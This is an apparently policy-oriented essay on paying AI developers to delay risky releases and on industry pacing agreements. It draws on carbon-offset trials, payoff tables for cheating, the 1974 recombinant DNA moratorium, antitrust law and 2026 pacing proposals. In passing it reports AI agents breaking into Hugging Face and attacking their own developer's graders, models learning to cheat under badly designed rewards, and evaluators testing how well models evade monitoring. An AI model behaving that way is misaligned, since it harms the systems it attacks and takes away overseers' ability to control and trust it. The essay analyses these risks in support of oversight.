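A payer wants additionality, meaning that the payment causes restraint that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose 40% of the developers that accept a payment of 50 would have held back without it. Each payment then buys an average benefit of 84 instead of 140, and is worth making only if the chance of a rival releasing a similar system is below about 40%, instead of 64%.

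Those developers would also be the first to apply. Amazon would gladly have accepted payment for keeping its face recognition service from the police, as would OpenAI for shelving its adult mode.

The best evidence that such payments can work comes from Uganda. Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017), in *Cash for carbon*, studied 121 villages. In 60 of them, chosen at random, a conservation charity offered forest owners $28 a year for each hectare they left uncut. The charity's staff made spot checks, and the researchers measured tree cover by satellite. Over the study period, villages with the offer lost 4.2% of their tree cover, and the other villages lost 9.1%.

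Only 32% of the eligible owners joined, but they were no less likely than their neighbours to have cut down trees without the payments. Jayachandran and colleagues calculated that if the 32% who joined had instead been the owners least likely to cut, the payments would have saved no forest.

The charity may have avoided that outcome partly because most of the owners who stayed out hadn't heard of the programme or didn't know what it involved. Whether an owner joined therefore depended less on how much they stood to gain. AI developers have lawyers and accountants who would study every clause of an offer. There are also too few leading developers to pay half of them at random and compare the results.

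The trial measured the effect of delaying tree cutting, and most payments to AI developers would also only delay a release. Jayachandran and colleagues estimated the climate benefit at 2.4 times the cost, assuming owners would make up for the missed cutting over four years. The benefit would be only 0.8 times the cost if owners caught up as soon as the payments stopped, but 14.8 times if they returned to their normal rate without catching up. The value of delaying an AI model would similarly depend on what the developer did after the delay and whether defenders had used the time to prepare.

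The researchers found no sign that owners had cut trees on nearby land instead, though they couldn't rule out extra cutting elsewhere in the country. Rival AI developers are a bigger problem, because a single rival can serve the whole world.

Sellers of carbon credits usually only have to predict how much forest would have disappeared without their project, whereas Uganda's forest owners had to take part in an experiment. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) checked those predictions at 26 sites in six countries. They compared each site with a blend of unprotected areas that had been losing trees at a similar rate before the project began. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. According to the University of Cambridge, the projects could have generated up to 89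 million credits by 2020, but only 5.4 million (6%) reflected additional carbon savings.

West and colleagues give several possible reasons. Projects often extended past trends into the future and then kept the same forecast for ten years, even if conditions changed. Some may also have exaggerated the threat to their forests to sell more credits. Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024) notes that Verra, which certified the projects, disputed West and colleagues' methods. Verra nevertheless took over setting the forecasts in November 2023.

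Later evidence is more favorable to the projects. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests, despite being oversold tenfold* reports that, across six evaluations of 44 projects, four in five projects had protected some forest, but sellers had issued almost 11 times too many credits. A payment can therefore do some good and still cost far more than it is worth. If a government overestimated the effect of an AI payment elevenfold, restraint that looked worth 140 would be worth about 13, and the government would have paid at least 50 for it.

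An AI developer could exaggerate more easily than a forest project, because it writes its own release plans and outsiders can't check them by satellite as they can forests. An outside body could set the forecast instead, using plans the company made before it knew about the payments. It could also compare the company's delay with what similar developers did over the same months, and withhold part of the money until it had made that comparison. With only a handful of developers to compare, the estimate would still be rough.

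### Building a model to collect the payment

To avoid paying for models that don't exist, a government could require developers to have a finished model that outsiders have tested, but it would then be offering money to anyone who builds a dangerous one.

Suppose a harmful model would cost 70 to build and bring in 50 on release, so no company builds it. If the government has just paid 95 to keep a similar model from being released, a company can spend 70 to build this one, threaten to release it, and make a profit of 25 when the government pays again. The public then pays 95 to prevent a harm that nobody would otherwise have caused. A company might also make its model more dangerous to raise the price.

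Something like this has happened with industrial gases. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol, they could earn carbon credits by destroying it. In 2015 Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported that plants in Russia had produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

Paying no more than the developer would have earned from release removes most of the temptation. If it were paid 50, the company in the example would lose 20 by building the model. But only the developer knows well what it would have earned, and it has an incentive to overstate the amount. The government could also limit its offer to models that existed before it announced the scheme. This would work once, but after that companies would expect another round.

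The developer could also take the money and keep using the model internally. If that did 30 of harm to outsiders and the developer paid for 20% of it, the deal would be worth 116 to everyone else instead of 140. The developer might also use the model to build a better successor, which the contract wouldn't cover unless that was written in. The charity in Uganda could look for stumps in the forest, but it is much harder to check what a company does on its own computers. Agreements between rival labs to hold back together have the same problem.

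### The objection to paying at all

Many people would object even if the payments worked. The people at risk never agreed to bear any harm, and asking them for at least 50 to avoid it resembles a protection racket. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The payment helped get the law passed, and people still find it shameful. Selling a risky AI model is far less wicked, but a buyout would likewise reward those responsible for the harm.

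This objection also has an economic side. Either a tax of 200 or a payment of 95 would persuade the developer in the first example to hold back a model it had already built. But the tax would discourage companies from going into the business of building dangerous models, whereas the payment would make that business more attractive. A government that can tax, sue or forbid should usually do so before it offers payment.

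Payment is easier to defend when the developer is doing nothing wrong. A model might help millions of people and harm others only because criminals misuse it. Asking its developer to give up lawful profits for the public good is much like taking a farmer's field to build a road, for which governments pay compensation. Payment may also be the only option when the developer is in another country, beyond the reach of the government's courts.

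Payments could also discourage developers that would hold back for free. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra without anyone paying it to. If a government had been offering money to hold systems back, the company would have had a reason to wait for an offer. In a Swedish experiment published in 2008, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson found that offering people about $7 to become blood donors cut the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%, but made no clear difference among men. When people could give the money to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared. An AI developer could also give its payment away, which would make its concern about harm easier for the public to believe. But it would still lose the 50 it could have made from release, so probably only a developer already close to holding back would agree.

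## Agreements to hold back together

A developer that waits while its rivals release similar models loses customers and may protect nobody. If the rivals wait too, its customers have nothing better to switch to and the public gets the full benefit of the delay. A developer can therefore make a conditional commitment, a promise to hold back for as long as the others do. Anthropic came close to making one in 2026. It wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, as Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

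An appeal without such a condition had already failed. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, asked all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks the labs didn't pause because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### When cheating pays

Suppose the two labs from the earlier example receive their payoffs monthly. Each gets 6 a month if both wait and 2 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. They agree to wait for 12 months, and each will release as soon as it discovers that the other has cheated. The table gives the totals for the year if any cheating starts on the first day.

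| Time to discover cheating | Each lab, if both wait | Cheating lab | Honest lab | Each lab, if both release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 72 | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| 6 months | 72 | 60 | 12 | 24 |
| 9 months | 72 | 78 | 6 | 24 |
| Never | 72 | 96 | 0 | 24 |

A lab gains by cheating from the start only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. Quick discovery also reduces how much an honest lab loses by trusting a rival that cheats. If discovery takes a month, the honest lab ends up with 22, only 2 less than if both had released immediately. It should therefore keep the agreement even if it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other lab will. If discovery takes six months, it should keep the agreement only if it thinks that chance is more than 50%.

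A fixed end date weakens the agreement. A lab that cheats in the last month gets 8 instead of 6, and the other lab finds out too late to respond. Each lab knows this, so each has a reason to cheat a month earlier. The labs could agree on a penalty for late cheating, or they could end the agreement when some safety goal is met, so that neither knows which month will be the last. With an uncertain end, and if cheating is discovered after a month, a lab that cheats loses more than it gains as long as the agreement has more than a one-in-three chance each month of lasting another.

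The biggest weakness is that the honest lab may be unable to catch up. If the cheating lab keeps some of the customers it won and still gets 5 a month after discovery, it gains by cheating as long as it stays hidden for at least four months. If it gets more than 6 a month permanently, it gains however quickly the other lab finds out. This could happen if a lab used the model it had promised not to build to develop an even better one.

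### How biologists paused their own work

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions graded by risk, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned into rules the following year.

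These scientists had much less to gain from cheating than an AI company does. Academics get credit for an experiment by publishing it, which reveals that they did it, whereas a company can profit from work it keeps secret. The scientists also had no customers to lose by waiting a few months. Most of them depended on public grants that they could have lost by cheating, and they and their staff would have been the first people exposed to a dangerous microbe.

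Commercial competition made the later rules harder to keep. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the rat insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the result and repeated the work. The start-up Genentech won the race for human insulin in 1978. It had made the gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less than copying a natural one. A rival team from Harvard had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England.

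### The employees' letter and Amodei's two essays

Staff made the AI industry's first joint appeal of 2026. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July, asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary. More than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed it, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories didn't promise to slow anything down themselves. OpenAI supported the letter and said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

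The letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Sam Altman later said the industry might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

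- Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now believed that spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

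The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. President Trump disagreed, calling the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported.

At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit might require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which Amodei said could grow (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed the initial training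 of its next model by at least six weeks.

The wait restricts internal use, which a delayed release does not. The developer also loses fewer immediate sales than it would by delaying release, because customers could use the new model in the meantime. If each model has to wait before it helps build its successor, a 60-day rule allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day rule allows four, however fast AI does the research. Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26, which is a very loose limit on its own. A developer might also get around the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a powerful new model.

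### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's reply

OpenAI wants developers to agree on how capable models may become, rather than on how long to wait. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers not cross common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He would set the limits using perplexity and other measurements.

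Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of 25%, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, its perplexity would be 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any reinforcement learning.

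OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* said that shared standards should keep cautious developers from falling behind. The company had paused training in September without knowing whether other labs were following comparable standards. It proposed no penalty for a developer that crosses a limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI's models, which used an index of their abilities after all training.

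| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss has three drawbacks. The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, which was more capable. The second is that developers could easily game the limit. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores already vary with the test text and with how a developer divides text into tokens. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat.

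Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would test finished models' abilities and how well they evade monitoring, bring in outside auditors, and add a wait before internal use. The two companies therefore agree on more than the exchange suggests. Computing power, which some existing laws use, is also a flawed measure. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, the level above which California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model.

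### What the White House accord requires

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Altman has said that discussing perplexity could help the companies keep their promise under the accord to set standards. Neither deadline requires a company to delay a model.

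| Proposal or commitment | Legally binding? | What a developer gets for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | No | Nothing |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Nothing from rivals |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | Only if Congress passes a law | American rivals have to wait too |
| OpenAI's common limits | No | Rivals stop at the same limit, if they agree |
| White House accord | No | Nothing |

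None of these would pay a developer to wait. The two proposals for common rules would reward restraint indirectly, by preventing less cautious rivals from gaining sales. A company's own promise could also become partly binding under California's SB 53 if the company included the promise in its safety framework, though the fines are too small to matter much to Anthropic.

Congress was considering a stronger measure, the Frontier Act. According to WLRN, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill could stop a dangerous project, but it wouldn't set a common pace for the industry.

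### How to tell whether a rival is waiting

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express compares pacing AI development with nuclear arms control. The 1963 test ban treaty covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It didn't cover underground explosions, which they couldn't detect. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

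The evidence of whether a company is keeping an agreement to hold back is inside the company. Computing records show when a training run started, and access logs show which models researchers used. Someone has to be on site to read these records and check that they are complete.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

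thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. Some limits are reasonable, since a report describing a lab's training methods would help its rivals catch up. But a company might also argue that the start date of a training run is confidential, and that is exactly what the other labs would need to know. Delays matter too. If assessors find a breach after two months and publish it four months later, a cheat has six months' head start, and in the example above the other lab would then need a better than even chance of honesty to join.

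METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company only whether the other had kept an agreement to wait. That would build trust without revealing how close a rival's next model is. However, the announced terms were written for reports on safety, and the companies have not yet agreed to wait. Assessors at these two companies also wouldn't see what other developers are doing.

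Some critics doubt that the assessors are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR takes no money from AI companies but gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The Accenture contract looks like the greater problem, because a firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a strong reason to keep that client happy. That incentive would be weaker if all developers paid into a shared fund and a government body chose the assessors.

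### Why agreeing to wait may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade unreasonably. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat some kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", which means companies can't defend them by giving good reasons. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and Felstead warns that a promise not to develop or release products looks very much like an agreement of that kind.

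A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The judges held that the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, so defendants can't argue that it is too dangerous for their industry. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI labs, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people who never dealt with them.

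The legal risk of an agreement depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would then pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but no lab can count on the others to pause. A formal contract between the labs carries the most risk. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor would carry less, but one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market. The terms that make an agreement reliable, such as notification, inspection and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the agreement exists.

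Plaintiffs who win can collect three times what they lost. If a delay cost 20 million subscribers $5 each, they could demand $300 million, all of it from any one of the labs. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported one such case nine days after Amodei's September essay. Companies can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to carry it out, and Anthropic released a new Opus model soon after the essay, which doesn't fit well with an agreement to restrict output. Still, the case shows why a company's lawyers would be nervous about anything more definite.

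The White House's involvement wouldn't necessarily protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies for fixing prices, although they argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and gone along with it. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. The analysis also notes that Amodei himself suggested government mediation or waivers of competition law.

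AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026) in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" and suspects that the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

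Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says genuine cooperation on safety is already legal. That is probably true of sharing information about security flaws, which the government encouraged in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has invited labs to bring him specific concerns. A lab could ask for a formal opinion on a written plan before carrying it out, though this wouldn't prevent private lawsuits.

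Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. It would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement. Competitors may lawfully lobby together for such a law, even if it would reduce competition between them. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would therefore be legally much safer as legislation than as a deal between Anthropic and OpenAI.

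### Whether China would use the time to catch up

An American agreement would do little good if Chinese developers released equally dangerous models a few months later. The best downloadable models are Chinese, and they trail closed models by about four months. If their makers kept up their pace, two 60-day waits would use up that lead.

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips. In November he wrote that he rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei supports. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so a slowdown at the leading labs would probably slow them a little too.

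Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the September plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect an American monopoly. It is hard to ask a country to slow down with you while you are trying to widen your lead over it. The New Indian Express applies a model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the case that best fits Amodei's plan, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect.

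Sharing evidence of accidents is more useful than it might seem. The American government has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither country could use a hotline to verify that the other is holding back, but a Chinese official who reads about agents attacking their own developer's graders may become less keen to win the AI race.

### Whether the leaders are protecting themselves

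A pause tends to preserve the ranking of companies, so the one in front has the most to gain. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. The American Conservative predicts that heavy regulation would crush start-ups, which can't afford the compliance staff that Anthropic can.

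Congress could spare most start-ups by exempting smaller developers, as SB 53 largely does, but this wouldn't help a bigger challenger that had nearly caught up with the leaders and then had to wait with them. That challenger would also have the strongest reason to cheat. If a pause left the leader with 9 a month and the challenger with 3, the total would still be 12, as in the first example, but the challenger would gain 5 a month, rather than 2, by releasing secretly.

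Amodei's motives matter less if someone else sets and enforces the rules. He says nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, opposes weakening their liability to people they harm, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws. These positions would cost Anthropic money. An exemption from competition law would be more suspicious, especially if it let the companies discuss prices or customers. They don't need to discuss either to agree on a safety test.

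Others, including Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, think pacing is far too weak and want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. If such a system can't be made safe, waiting 90 days between generations would only postpone the disaster. Amodei believes it can be made safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

### What patients and other users would lose

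Waiting also delays whatever good the next model would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a future model led to treatments that saved 10,000 lives a year, postponing it by 75 days would mean about 2,050 more deaths. For a disaster that would kill 10 million people, the wait would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.02 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the case for waiting depends on whether researchers have specific work to do in those 75 days.

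The biologists' moratorium can support either side. The experiments turned out to be much safer than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted it. But the scientists couldn't have known the result in advance, and they paused some experiments for only a few months while continuing the rest of their research. Existing AI models would likewise stay on sale under both Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals, so a hospital could keep using one it already had.
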